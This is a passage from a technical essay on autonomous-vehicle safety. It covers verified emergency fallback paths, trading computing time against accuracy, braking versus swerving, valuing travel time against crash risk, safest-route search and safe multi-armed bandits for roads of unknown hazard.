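The fifth step makes a missed deadline harmless. If the computer is too slow or the traffic too complicated to verify a new plan in time, the car still has an emergency path that the software has already verified. It can resume normal driving as soon as a new plan passes verification.

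A car with a short list of actions can work in the same order. The software first verifies that the car can hold its speed for a moment and then brake, and it uses the remaining time to check the exit and the lane change. If it finishes neither of those two checks in time, the car brakes, which requires no further calculation.

Pek and Althoff start the emergency path as late as possible, reasoning that designers usually want a safety system to intervene only at the last moment. This avoids needless braking but leaves no margin for error. Suppose the car in the example starts braking 78 m from the queue, based on a planned deceleration of 4 m/s². If a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the car hits the queue at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h).

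They ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 series. In one, they gave the car a malicious planner that chose random speeds and made it weave from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy car, and the emergency path stopped it just short of the dummy. Each check took less than 40 milliseconds, the time a car at 25 m/s takes to travel a metre. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* reports a similar result for recorded urban traffic, where the safety layer kept the car to safe paths even though the planner did not account for other road users.

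A fallback that triggers too often would make the car undrivable, so Pek and Althoff also recorded a human driver on a 17 km route into Munich in afternoon traffic. They ran the software on the recordings to see when it would have taken over. In the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks, found a new emergency path in 98.4 per cent of them, and would have used the stored path in the other 101. Pek and Althoff judged just under half of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely.

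The remaining 54 were false alarms. Most arose because the software lacked right-of-way rules, and in about a quarter the solver failed to find an emergency path, probably because of numerical errors. If the checks were evenly spaced over a 23-minute drive, 54 of them would amount to about 12 seconds of unnecessary fallback. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30 per cent. That is tolerable, although recorded traffic cannot show how the driver behind would have coped with the sudden slowing.

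### Trading accuracy for computing time

A fallback protects the car when the software runs late, but if the software is always late, the car will do little except brake. Engineers can make the software faster by using simpler components, but these are usually less accurate. Gog (2020) wrote in *Designing Software Systems to Support Safe Autonomous Driving* that a lax deadline may lead to accidents in an emergency, while a tight one may require components so inaccurate that they cause unsafe manoeuvres themselves.

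The best compromise between speed and accuracy depends on the situation. For example, an accurate vision system might take 0.4 s and recognise a stationary queue at 150 m, while a quick one takes 0.1 s but recognises it only at 100 m. At 25 m/s, the quick system saves 0.3 s of computing but loses 2 s of warning. But if a car cuts in 30 m ahead, both systems can see it, and the quick one responds 7.5 m earlier.

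A fixed deadline is therefore wrong some of the time. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) built driving software whose deadlines change as the car drives. The software is designed to be as accurate as the current deadline allows, and one part of it manages the deadlines for all the others. Over 50 km of deliberately difficult driving scenarios, the car had 68 per cent fewer collisions than with earlier ways of running the same kind of software. Because the scenarios were so difficult, the figure is a poor guide to crash rates in ordinary traffic, but it suggests that the timing of computation affects safety.

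The safety check can also work to a variable deadline. Its workload depends on the number of road users, which can range from a few to more than 100 at a busy urban junction. Gruber and Althoff's method, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, starts with a crude prediction and refines it for as long as time allows. In the crudest prediction, another vehicle can reach its top speed instantly in any direction. For a vehicle limited to 36 m/s, this gives a circle of radius 36 m after one second. If the car's path stays clear of the circle, the software can approve it at once.

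If the path crosses the circle, the software adds a model with limited acceleration. For the car at 20 m/s in the earlier example, this leaves only an 8 m stretch of road. A third model assumes that the vehicle follows its lane. The vehicle's true position must lie inside all three regions, so each new model can only shrink the area the car has to avoid. The software also saves time by reusing most of its predictions from the previous cycle.

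With this method, a check interrupted for lack of time is more cautious and may reject more good lane changes. It is no less safe, because its guarantee depends on the same assumptions as a completed check's. Dropping some road users from the calculation would also save time, but it would remove the guarantee.

Computing time matters during training too. If a simulator pauses the traffic while the software computes, the car can learn to rely on actions that would no longer be available on the road. In the motorway example, software that needs 0.6 s to decide has already missed the deadline for a lane change at constant speed. The simulator should keep the traffic moving during computation and apply the fallback action whenever a decision is late.

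### Braking or swerving at the last moment

Braking is the simplest emergency action, but at higher speeds a swerve can still avoid a collision after it is too late to brake. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during a swerve grows only in proportion to speed. In the formula Pek and Althoff use, moving sideways by a distance w at a lateral acceleration a takes √(2w / a) seconds, plus the steering delay. For a 3.5 m lane and 8 m/s², that is 0.94 s, excluding the delay.

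At 25 m/s, the car travels 23 m while swerving clear of the obstacle, but it needs 39 m to stop at 8 m/s². At 10 m/s, it needs 9 m to swerve and 6 m to stop. The two distances are equal at about 15 m/s (54 km/h). The formula underestimates the distance needed to swerve, because the car would still be moving sideways at 7.5 m/s when it cleared the obstacle. Allowing time to straighten up raises the break-even speed to about 21 m/s.

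Human drivers seem to make a similar trade. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer model of a driver who keeps to a plan until enough evidence builds up that it is failing, then looks for a new one. The researchers compared the model with human data from earlier studies. When the car in front braked hard, the model usually braked without swerving at low speeds and usually swerved, with or without braking, at high speeds. At 15 m/s, it swerved more often when the gap was shorter. The researchers say that nobody has yet tested these particular patterns on real drivers.

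The model also divides a driver's response time into stages. In one run at 15 m/s, the simulated driver took 0.6 s to notice that the car ahead was braking, 0.6 s to accept that its plan was failing and 0.2 s to move its foot to the brake. At 25 m/s, a car would travel 35 m during a 1.4 s delay. Urgency shortens the delay, but only to a limit. The average response time stayed at about one second for all gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 s, and the simulated driver sometimes crashed at the shortest gap.

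A driver who responds faster still needs to know what the other driver will do. In one simulator scenario, an oncoming car drifted straight into the driver's path, and most people crashed, apparently because they couldn't tell which side would be clear. The model crashed in 82 per cent of runs, and in 52 per cent when it evaluated ten times as many plans. A version that predicted the other car's path without any uncertainty swerved quickly and avoided every crash. Its success was partly luck, because the same swerve could have caused a collision if the oncoming car had turned back into its lane.

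Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, examined what a machine could achieve in the last moments before impact. They simulated a car approaching a T-junction where a truck blocks the road. They estimate that dodging the truck is feasible with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 s left, and that a controlled drift, in which the tyres slide, is feasible with 0.3 to 1.0 s left. The success rates on a dry road rise steeply with the time available:

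| Time to collision | Dodging | Braking only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.7 s | 26% | 15% |
| 0.7 to 1.3 s | 77% | 47% |
| More than 1.3 s | 100% | 87% |

The paper's main result is that steering avoids 81 per cent of collisions and braking alone 45 per cent, but its figures are not quite consistent. Weighting each row of the table by its number of simulations gives about 70 per cent for steering and 50 per cent for braking. The text also gives braking a success rate of zero above about 56 km/h, while the detailed results give 18 per cent. Steering probably helps when there is room, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. When the passage beside the truck was narrow, steering never succeeded and braking worked half the time, though only eight tests varied the width.

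A swerve is an unreliable fallback for the car approaching the queue. At 25 m/s, the car could still swerve around the last vehicle from 23 m away, long after an ordinary lane change had become impossible. But the swerve requires an empty left lane, and in the example a fast car is coming up in that lane. The software can't treat the swerve as a fallback unless it has checked that the left lane is clear.

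### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Engineers like stopping as a fallback because a stationary car cannot run into anyone, though other vehicles can still run into it. When Pek and Althoff's software plans to brake in the car's own lane, it does not account for vehicles behind the car, because the law requires their drivers to keep a safe distance.

That assumption is weakest just after a bend. Suppose a car stops on a motorway where drivers behind can see only 80 m ahead. A driver who arrives at 25 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 103 m to stop, and so hits the stopped car at nearly 14 m/s (49 km/h).

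Stopping also gives up the ability to steer. Schumann and colleagues tested a version of their model that reacted to danger immediately instead of waiting for evidence to build up. When an oncoming car strayed partly into the driver's lane, this version braked early and stopped because neither side was clearly safe yet. By the time one side was, it was stationary and could not move aside, so it usually crashed. The full model kept moving and usually escaped by steering towards the shoulder. Immediate braking did prevent crashes in another scenario, where a car turned into the driver's path at a junction, so no single fallback suits every case.

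A stopped car can also cause problems for other road users. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists robotaxis shutting down in San Francisco during the December 2025 power outage among the past difficulties of Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. CBS News gives no figures for the number of cars or the length of the delays.

When stopping is the fallback action, a fleet of autonomous cars is more likely to block traffic than human drivers are. If one driver loses confidence at a junction and stops, others can usually get round. Cars that share the same software may all stop at once, and although stopping is cautious for each car, together they can block a whole district, including its ambulances. A test with one car would never reveal this problem, so engineers need to simulate many cars using the fallback at the same time.

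A better fallback has to include a suitable place to stop. On a motorway, the car might brake in its lane if it has two seconds, but move to the hard shoulder if it has ten. At a junction where the signals have failed, it might cross slowly when the way is clear and stop on the far side. Each of these actions needs its own safety check, which takes time and may fail. A sensible approach is to keep a quick stop in reserve until the software has verified a better action.

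The same problem arises in a milder form when a car is waiting behind an obstruction. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about an automated car that catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty for the moment, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. The car can follow the cyclist for as long as necessary, so there is no physical deadline for deciding whether to overtake.

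The experts consistently put safety first, but they were flexible about the traffic rule and did not assume that waiting was always correct. Suryana and colleagues used the interviews to develop a framework that allows a car to break a rule when strict obedience would undermine more important values. The interviews provide professional judgements, not crash data, so they cannot show whether overtaking would be safer than waiting. They do suggest that a car that always waits would fall short of what many experts expect of a competent driver.

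## Weighing time saved against crash risk

A safety check often leaves a car with more than one acceptable action, and the quickest may not be the safest. In the motorway example, taking the exit ramp would save six minutes but could be slightly more dangerous than joining the queue. The software's developers have to decide how much extra crash risk to accept to save six minutes.

### What a minute is worth in risk

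Governments face the same question when they choose which road projects to fund. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a US Department of Transportation guide for applicants to one of its grant programmes, values an hour of one person's travel time at $21.80 and a statistical life at $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars. Saving a statistical life means preventing one death on average across a group, rather than saving a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to save one statistical life.

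Dividing one value by the other gives an exchange rate:

- One minute is worth $21.80 / 60, or about $0.36.
- At $13.7 million per death, that is equivalent to a death risk of 2.65 in 100 million.
- Six minutes are equivalent to about 1.6 in 10 million.

On these values, the exit is worth taking if it adds less than 1.6 in 10 million to the traveller's risk of death. Counting injuries and damage would lower the acceptable added risk. The same values equate one death with 628,000 hours of delay, or about 72 years.

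Ordinary driving carries risks of a similar size. If a human driver has a fatal accident about once in a million hours, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate, six minutes of driving carry a risk of about 1 in 10 million. A detour that adds six minutes of driving therefore adds risk as well as time, and must avoid a risk of at least about 2.6 in 10 million to be worth taking.

The exchange rate between time and crash risk changes over time and from one traveller to another. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) adjusts the value of a life for prices and incomes, which raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. Anyone who uses the newest figure needs a value of time in 2025 dollars. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* bases the value of time on a percentage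 of hourly income and on the purpose of the trip. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $37.20 an hour for business travel, which makes one minute equivalent to a 4.5 in 100 million risk of death. Some analysts argue that a saved minute is worth less than a sixtieth of a saved hour, because people can do little with it.

### Three rules, three different choices

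Engineers can combine time and risk in three ways:

- A weighted sum converts risk into minutes, adds the delay, and picks the action with the lowest total.
- A cap rejects every action whose risk is above a limit and picks the fastest of the rest.
- A strict order picks the action with the lowest risk and uses time only to break ties.

The rules can disagree even when there are only three actions to choose from. The delays and risks in this table are invented, and the last column uses the exchange rate of 2.65 in 100 million per minute.

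| Action | Delay | Death risk per 100 million | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and join the queue | 8 min | 4 | 9.5 min |
| Take the exit ramp | 2 min | 12 | 6.5 min |
| Change to the left lane | 0 min | 20 | 7.5 min |

If the car uses a weighted sum of time saved and crash risk, it takes the exit. If it caps crash risk at 25 in 100 million, all three actions are allowed, so it changes to the left lane, which is the fastest. If it ranks crash risk strictly ahead of time saved, it brakes.

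The main objection to a weighted sum is that a long enough delay can justify almost any risk. To avoid a two-hour wait, the car would accept an extra death risk of about 3 in a million, the same as in three hours of ordinary driving. A traveller might reasonably agree to that risk, but the formula would also allow it for a cyclist who had nothing to gain from the trip. Badly chosen weights can also lead to unsafe choices, as with the simulated cars that drove off the road because the penalty for doing so was smaller than for a collision.

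Discounting also distorts this calculation when a car learns from rewards. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99 per second, six minutes of delay count as only 97 seconds, while a crash in the next second counts almost in full. Even if the reward used the correct exchange rate, the car would therefore wait more often than its engineers intended.

Under a cap, the car ignores any risk below the limit. In the table, it accepts an extra risk of 8 in 100 million to arrive two minutes sooner than by the exit, and it would accept the same risk to save two seconds. Its choice also depends heavily on the limit. At 15 in 100 million it takes the exit, and at 10 it brakes. It is hard to see what could justify one limit over another, except a judgement about how much the time is worth.

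Under a strict order, time saved matters only when two actions have equal crash risk. Risk estimates are almost never exactly equal, so time would hardly ever count. The car would wait eight minutes to avoid an additional risk of one in 10 billion, although no estimate of traffic risk is nearly that accurate. If the rule also covered the decision to travel, the car would usually not set out, because staying parked is safer.

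Engineers might try to repair the strict order by treating small differences in risk as ties. Suppose they ignore differences of up to 5 in 100 million, and the choices are braking (8-minute delay, risk of 4 in 100 million), the exit (4 minutes, risk 8) and the left lane (no delay, risk 12). The exit beats braking because it is faster and their risks count as equal, and the left lane beats the exit for the same reason. But braking beats the left lane on safety, so each choice loses to another. Measuring every difference from the safest action avoids this cycle. The rule then caps risk at 5 in 100 million above the lowest available risk.

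A reasonable design would rule out any action that exceeds a cap on risk to people outside the car, then choose among the rest using a weighted sum of time saved and crash risk. The sum would mostly balance the passengers' time against their own safety, and they benefit from both.

### Who gains the time and who bears the risk

Adding up everyone's time and everyone's risk makes some sense for a public road, because the people who save time on it are largely the people who might crash on it. But a single car's decision can save time for one person while putting another at risk. If the car takes a ramp where someone is repairing a barrier, the passenger gains six minutes and the repair worker bears much of the risk.

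Four people in the car gain four times as much from the same six minutes as one person would, so the weighted sum oddly allows four times as much risk to the repair worker. Delays to other drivers have the same effect. If a waiting car holds up ten others for a minute, with 1.52 people in each (the average USDOT uses), their lost time is equivalent to a death risk of 4 in 10 million. The weighted sum would let the car impose that risk on one pedestrian to clear the road.

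Income raises a similar problem. If the software valued time by each passenger's income, a car carrying someone who earns three times the average would accept three times the risk to everybody else to save the same amount of time. Using one value of time for all passengers avoids this.

Even a uniform value for every life has critics. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value it places on a child's life, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that the agency's approach had no sound rationale. If engineers doubled the value for children, the risk a car could impose on a child to save one minute would halve, to about 1.3 in 100 million. To apply that lower limit, the car would need to recognise which pedestrians were children.

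Letting passengers choose how much crash risk to accept to save time would not make the trade-off fairer to other road users. Soheil Sohrabi, who co-authored a study of route safety in Texas, told Texas A&M Engineering that leaving the choice to users "may result in unethical decisions and unfair consequences", since crashes also affect others on the road.

Waiting is also risky, because a driver coming up behind may not notice the queue in time. In the table, joining the queue carries a risk of 4 in 100 million. If fog raised that to 13, the car would take the exit, which has a risk of 12, even under a strict order. The danger is probably greatest while the car is last in line and falls once others have stopped behind it, so software should not multiply a fixed risk by the minutes of waiting. Assigning waiting no risk at all would be a worse mistake, because the car would then wait whenever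 it was unsure.

### A game of chicken with seconds as the currency

Pedestrians also trade time against risk, and they adapt to how a car behaves. If a car always gives way, pedestrians learn that they can step in front of it, and on a busy street the car may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible solution with a real vehicle.

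The Sequential Chicken model divides an encounter between a car and a pedestrian into turns. On each turn, each chooses to go slowly or fast without knowing the other's choice. Going slowly loses time, but if neither gives way they collide. The model measures both losses in seconds, so the only number to set is the penalty for a crash.

Suppose, in a simplified single round, that giving way delays a pedestrian by 1 second and a crash is as bad as a delay of U seconds. If the car presses on with probability q, a pedestrian who also presses on loses the equivalent of qU seconds on average. Giving way is therefore better for the pedestrian when q is above 1/U. This threshold is 1 per cent if U is 100 and 33 per cent if U is 3.

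In the full model, each side becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will. This conflicts with a safety check that must reject any action that could hit a pedestrian. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat of coming uncomfortably close could replace the threat of a collision. That would be less dangerous, though a small error in judging the distance could still injure someone.

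In the experiment, 27 people each crossed the path of a small vehicle 20 times. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to a similar degree. A passenger held down a switch and could release it to stop the vehicle at once. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point to make the next contest closer. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contests, but because of these adjustments, that figure doesn't show who would win on an ordinary street.

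The vehicle did not hit anybody, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The model closely matched how people became more willing to give way as they approached, but the best fit put the crash penalty at only 3 seconds. At USDOT's values, 3 seconds of travel time are worth about two cents, and a death equals about 2.3 billion seconds.

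Soni and Fox had expected a far larger penalty for a real collision, perhaps millions of seconds, and offer several reasons for the low figure of 3 seconds. A collision at 0.2 m/s would hardly hurt, and participants knew that someone could stop the vehicle. The model also counts a "crash" whenever both sides enter the same small area, which includes near misses that are merely unpleasant. The fitting method may also have contributed, since it assumed that both sides gave a crash the same penalty, while the vehicle used a penalty of 100 seconds. The 3-second figure therefore describes how people behave around a slow, supervised vehicle and is unsuitable as the collision penalty in a car's reward function.

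If a pedestrian considered a crash as bad as losing billions of seconds, a tiny chance of the car pressing on would in theory be enough to change their behaviour. But people cannot tell a car that presses on once in two billion encounters from one that never does. To influence them, the car would have to press on far more often than the theory requires.

### Finding the safest route

Taking the exit also changes the car's route, which consists of many stretches of road. Navigation software usually finds the fastest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from the start:

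1. It records the lowest cost found so far for reaching each junction.
2. It takes the junction with the lowest recorded cost that it has not yet dealt with, and works out the cost of continuing to each neighbouring junction.
3. If it has found a cheaper way to a neighbour, it replaces the old cost.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it deals with the destination.

This works when costs add up along the route and none is negative. Minutes meet both conditions, but crash probabilities don't quite add up. If the stretches are independent and stretch i has a crash probability pᵢ, the chance of completing the whole route safely is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

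−log(1 − p_route) = −log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₂) − …

Each stretch now has a weight of −log(1 − pᵢ), which is never negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm can find the route with the lowest crash probability. For example, two stretches with crash probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 have weights of 0.1054 and 0.2231. These add up to 0.3285, which is the negative natural logarithm of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At realistic probabilities of about one in a million, −log(1 − pᵢ) is nearly equal to pᵢ, so adding the probabilities would almost always give the same route.

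Krumm and Horvitz (2017) use this method in *Risk-Aware Planning* and point out that a trip on safer roads can still be more dangerous if it is longer. If each stretch of a longer route is half as risky as each stretch of a shorter one, the longer route is safer only if it has fewer than about twice as many stretches.

A weighted sum of time and risk is just as easy to search, because each stretch still has a single value to minimize. A strict order needs only a second comparison to break ties.

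#### Why a cap makes the search harder

With a cap on risk, the algorithm can no longer keep only the best route to each junction. Suppose a car can reach a junction in 5 minutes with a risk of 8, or in 7 minutes with a risk of 3, and the cap for the trip is 10. If the rest of the trip adds a risk of 1, the car should take the quicker route. If it adds 4, the quicker route exceeds the cap and only the slower one is allowed. The algorithm has to keep both routes until it has searched far enough to calculate the remaining risk.

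The planner can discard a route that takes 8 minutes with a risk of 4, because the 7-minute route is faster and has a lower risk. Even so, the number of combinations of time and risk it must store can double at every junction, reaching about a million after 20 junctions. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

The software can limit how much it stores by rounding each risk up to a whole number of steps. With a cap of 100 steps, it then needs at most 101 entries for each junction, one for each possible total from 0 to 100. Because it rounds up, it never accepts a route that exceeds the cap, but it may reject one that was barely within it.

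Another shortcut is to run a weighted-sum search repeatedly, increasing the weight on risk until the route meets the cap. Each search is fast, but together they can miss the best permitted route. Suppose one route has a delay of 8 minutes and a risk of 4, another has a delay of 5 minutes and a risk of 14, and a third has no delay and a risk of 20. With a cap of 15, the best choice is the route with the 5-minute delay. But no weight gives that route the lowest sum, so as the weight increases, the search switches directly from the fastest route to the safest.

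### What three studies of real roads found

Krumm and Horvitz applied their method to Minneapolis, using 15,401 crashes reported over 30 months. They trained one model to estimate the traffic on each road and another to estimate the chance of a crash from 29 features, including traffic, slope, weather and nearby buildings. They then compared the fastest and safest routes between 100 pairs of places at three times of day.

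On average, the safest route took 1.69 times as long as the fastest and had 0.53 times the crash probability. The mean time rose from 13.1 to 22.5 minutes, while the mean crash probability fell from 8.9 to 4.6 in a million. Most travellers would probably reject that trade-off, but a compromise route can reduce the risk with much less delay. Between one pair of places, a route only 30 seconds longer than the fastest cut the crash probability by 34 per cent, from 13.8 to 9.1 in a million.

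At USDOT's value of time, the safest route costs a person travelling alone an average of $3.41 and lowers the probability of a crash by 4.3 in a million, or about $790,000 per crash prevented. The compromise costs 18 cents and lowers it by 4.7 in a million, or about $39,000 per crash prevented. Counting only deaths, the compromise would justify its cost if one person died in every 350 crashes. The safest route would need one death in every 17, far more than city crashes usually cause. Injuries would add to the benefit of both.

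These dollar figures depend on the absolute crash probabilities, which may still be too high. The training data contained as many crashes as non-crashes, which inflated the probabilities, so Krumm and Horvitz scaled them down to match the number of crashes in the city. However, their printed formula adds up one car's crash probability on every road without multiplying by the number of cars there. If the software used this formula, the probabilities are still too high, and preventing a crash costs more than estimated. The comparison between routes would hardly change, since the same factor applies to every road.

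The study also left out federal highways because the city's data did not cover them. It calculated travel times from speed limits, without traffic lights or congestion, and congestion might change which route is fastest. The study did not account for crash severity either. A road with few crashes could still be the more dangerous choice if those crashes happen at high speed.

Dominique Lord and Soheil Sohrabi compared routes between five metropolitan areas in Texas, using more than 29,000 road segments. Texas A&M Engineering reports that a route with an 8 per cent shorter travel time could raise the risk of a crash by 23 per cent. The 23 per cent figure is a poor guide to any particular trip, because the trade-off varies by route. For the trip between Dallas-Fort Worth and Bryan-College Station, Texas A&M Engineering reports the same time saving but a 20 per cent increase in crash risk. Between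 Austin and Houston, a route that took 11 per cent longer reduced the daily crash probability by only 1 per cent.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) instead predicted crash risk from near misses between vehicles, which they identified in data from ten drones that filmed traffic over central Athens. UBC's *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers* reports that the safest route tended to be 22 per cent safer than the fastest, which was 11 per cent faster. Only 23 per cent of the fastest routes were also the safest. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a few days of filming can produce plenty of data. The weakness is that the ratio of crashes to near misses may differ from one road to another.

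This table puts the three results on the same footing, with the fastest route as the baseline.

| Place | Extra time on the safest route | Reduction in risk | Evidence for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 69% | 47% | Reported crashes |
| Texas | about 9% | about 19% | Crash history, road and weather data |
| Athens | about 11% | 22% | Near misses filmed by drones |

All three studies found that the fastest route is often not the safest. They differ on how much time the safer route adds, which is unsurprising because one covers a city without its main highways, another covers long trips between cities, and the third covers a small part of a city centre. UBC adds that routes between the fastest and the safest would offer safety benefits that far outweigh the extra time. The compromise route in Minneapolis supports that claim, though it is only one example.

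#### When many cars follow the same advice

A road can stop saving time if too many cars take it. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Autonomous Vehicles in Stochastic Congestion Games* (Yekkehkhany and Nagi, 2020) discusses a standard example with two routes to the same place. Town streets take an hour on average however many people use them, while a highway takes an hour if everyone uses it and half an hour if half of them do. Each driver expects the highway to be at least as fast, so all of them take it, and the average trip takes an hour. If half had used the town streets, the average would have been 45 minutes.

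Travel times in the paper also vary from day to day. If everyone took the highway, the town streets would be quicker six times out of ten, even though the average times are the same. Yekkehkhany and Nagi use "risk" to mean the risk of a long delay, not of a crash, but their point also affects any comparison of delay with crash risk. The six minutes saved at the exit are an estimate, and if a fleet's cars all turn off together, they may save much less.

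The crash risk can change too. Krumm and Horvitz warn that if a navigation service sends many drivers down the same roads, someone has to monitor how the extra traffic affects crashes there.

### Do human crash risks apply to automated cars?

The crash histories in Minneapolis and Texas, like the values Krumm and Horvitz calculated from them, mostly describe human drivers. Some of the causes are specific to people. The Minneapolis model includes the angle between the road and the sun because low sun dazzles drivers, and the sun's elevation was the sixth most important of its 29 features. Glare can also affect a camera, but a car that measures distance by laser may cope much better. The Texas researchers found poor lighting on some of the more dangerous local roads, which should also affect such a car less. They also found bad drainage, which could matter just as much or more.

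A lower overall crash rate would not matter much for choosing the safest route if it fell equally on every road. It probably won't, because an automated car can reduce its own mistakes much more easily than those of other people. Here is an invented example, with crashes per million trips:

| Route | Caused by the car's driver | Caused by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street, human driver | 3 | 6 | 9 |
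| Country road, human driver | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| City street, automated car | 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Country road, automated car | 1.2 | 4 | 5.2 |

The automated car makes 80 per cent fewer mistakes on both roads. The city street is safer for a human driver, but the country road is safer for the automated car, so software that relied on human crash records would choose the wrong route. An automated car may also have weaknesses that do not appear in human crash records, such as misreading a temporary road layout.

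Even if the ranking stayed the same, a safer car could make a faster but riskier route worth taking. Suppose a human driver in Texas is making a three-hour trip, with a fatal accident risk of one in a million per hour. The faster route saves 8 per cent of the time, or about 14 minutes, which at USDOT's values is worth a death risk of 0.38 in a million. If fatal accidents rise by the same 23 per cent as all crashes, the faster route adds 0.69 in a million, so it is not worth taking. For an automated car with a fifth of the human risk, it adds 0.14 in a million and becomes the better choice.

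Automation could also lower the value of time saved, because someone who can read or sleep in the car loses less from a delay than someone who has to drive. If it halved the value of an hour, the time saved on the faster Texas route would justify an added risk of only 0.19 in a million. An automated car with a fifth of the human risk would still take that route, but one with a third of the human risk would not.

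Engineers therefore need crash or near-miss rates from automated cars, broken down by road type and by who caused each event. UBC's researchers are extending their work to cities including Boston, where test vehicles produce data on traffic and crash risk as well as on their own movements. A fleet will collect plenty of this data on roads it already uses but little on alternative routes, so the risk of those routes will remain unknown until some car drives them.

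## Trying a route or manoeuvre whose hazard is unknown

If nobody has recorded how dangerous a road is, a car can find out only by driving it or by using reports from others who have. The exit ramp in the motorway example may be such a road. If it is, a planner that relies on known crash rates can't estimate its risk, and the first car to take the ramp is testing how dangerous it is.

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown average payoffs and pulls one lever at a time. The player learns about a machine only by pulling its lever, and each pull on a poor machine costs money. For a car, the levers are routes or other discrete actions, and the payoff could be minutes saved. Researchers measure performance by regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best action. The basic model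 assumes that a choice doesn't change the next situation, which is roughly true for a car that reaches the same junction every morning but not for one halfway through a merge.

A common strategy is to rate each option by the highest average payoff consistent with the data. Suppose that after five trips the exit's average saving could be anything from 1 to 7 minutes, while 200 trips on a side street put its average saving between 4 and 5. The car takes the exit, because 7 is more than 5. As the car collects data, the range for the exit shrinks, and if the top of that range falls below the side street's, the car switches. This strategy does not distinguish roads that save less time than hoped from roads that are dangerous.

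### Two ways to treat an unknown hazard

In a safe bandit problem, each alternative has an unknown hazard rate as well as a payoff. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies a version in which the learner observes both a payoff and a measure of risk after every choice. An alternative is safe if its true average risk is no higher than a set limit.

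The data give only a range that probably contains the true rate. A cautious rule accepts an alternative if the top of the range is within the limit, while an optimistic rule accepts it if the bottom is. Suppose the hazard is having to brake hard for standing water, and the limit is 5 per cent of trips. The figures are invented, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Route | Hazards so far | Range for the true rate | Cautious rule | Optimistic rule |
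|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 2 in 400 trips | 0.1% to 1.8% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Exit ramp | 1 in 20 trips | 0.1% to 24.9% | Rejects | Accepts |
| Back road | 8 in 40 trips | 9.1% to 35.7% | Rejects | Rejects |
| New road | No trips | 0% to 100% | Rejects | Accepts |

Before the first trip, every road's hazard is as uncertain as the new road's, so the cautious rule rejects them all. It therefore needs at least one alternative that engineers already know to be safe. Even then, it can get stuck on the main road forever, because it never takes the exit and so never narrows the range of the exit's possible hazard. The optimistic rule can't get stuck in this way, but the algorithm of Chen and colleagues starts by choosing every alternative once, and one of them may be a flooded ramp.

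### What the two rules guarantee

The cautious rule can make progress if trying one action reveals something about another. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) assumes that payoff and hazard both depend linearly on an action's features, through the same unknown numbers. Its algorithm first picks random actions from a small set that would be safe whatever those numbers were. It uses the results to narrow the range of possible values, then accepts only actions that are safe under every value still possible. With high probability, it never exceeds the hazard limit.

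This caution slows the search for the best action. Over T choices, regret grows roughly as √T if the best safe action lies inside the limit by a known margin, and as T^(2/3) if it lies exactly on the limit. Going from 10,000 choices to a million therefore multiplies regret by about 10 in the first case and 22 in the second. Regret per choice shrinks in both cases, but more slowly in the second.

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, distinguish hard enforcement, which allows no violations, from soft enforcement, under which violations must grow more slowly than the number of choices. Their hard method picks a promising action using randomly perturbed estimates, then moves it towards a known safe action until it is certain enough to be within the limit. Its regret bound contains the factor 1 + (payoff gap / safety margin), where the payoff gap is how much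 less the known safe action earns than the best one, and the safety margin is how far inside the limit it is. With a payoff gap of 4, the factor is 3 if the margin is 2 but 41 if the margin is 0.1, so a starting action that is barely safe is not much help.

Moving part of the way towards a safe action, like projection, suits speed or steering angle but not a short list of discrete actions. For example, a path halfway between staying on the motorway and taking the exit leads into the barrier between them. Chen and colleagues note that the results of Amani and colleagues do not extend to discrete actions.

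Their own optimistic rule does work on a list of options. They prove that the expected number of unsafe choices grows only logarithmically with the total number of choices, so going from 10,000 choices to a million raises it by about half. In one simulation of 50,000 choices, the rule made about 550 unsafe ones, while two earlier methods, which limit risk only on average, made at least 8,000.

#### Why a few errors can be too many

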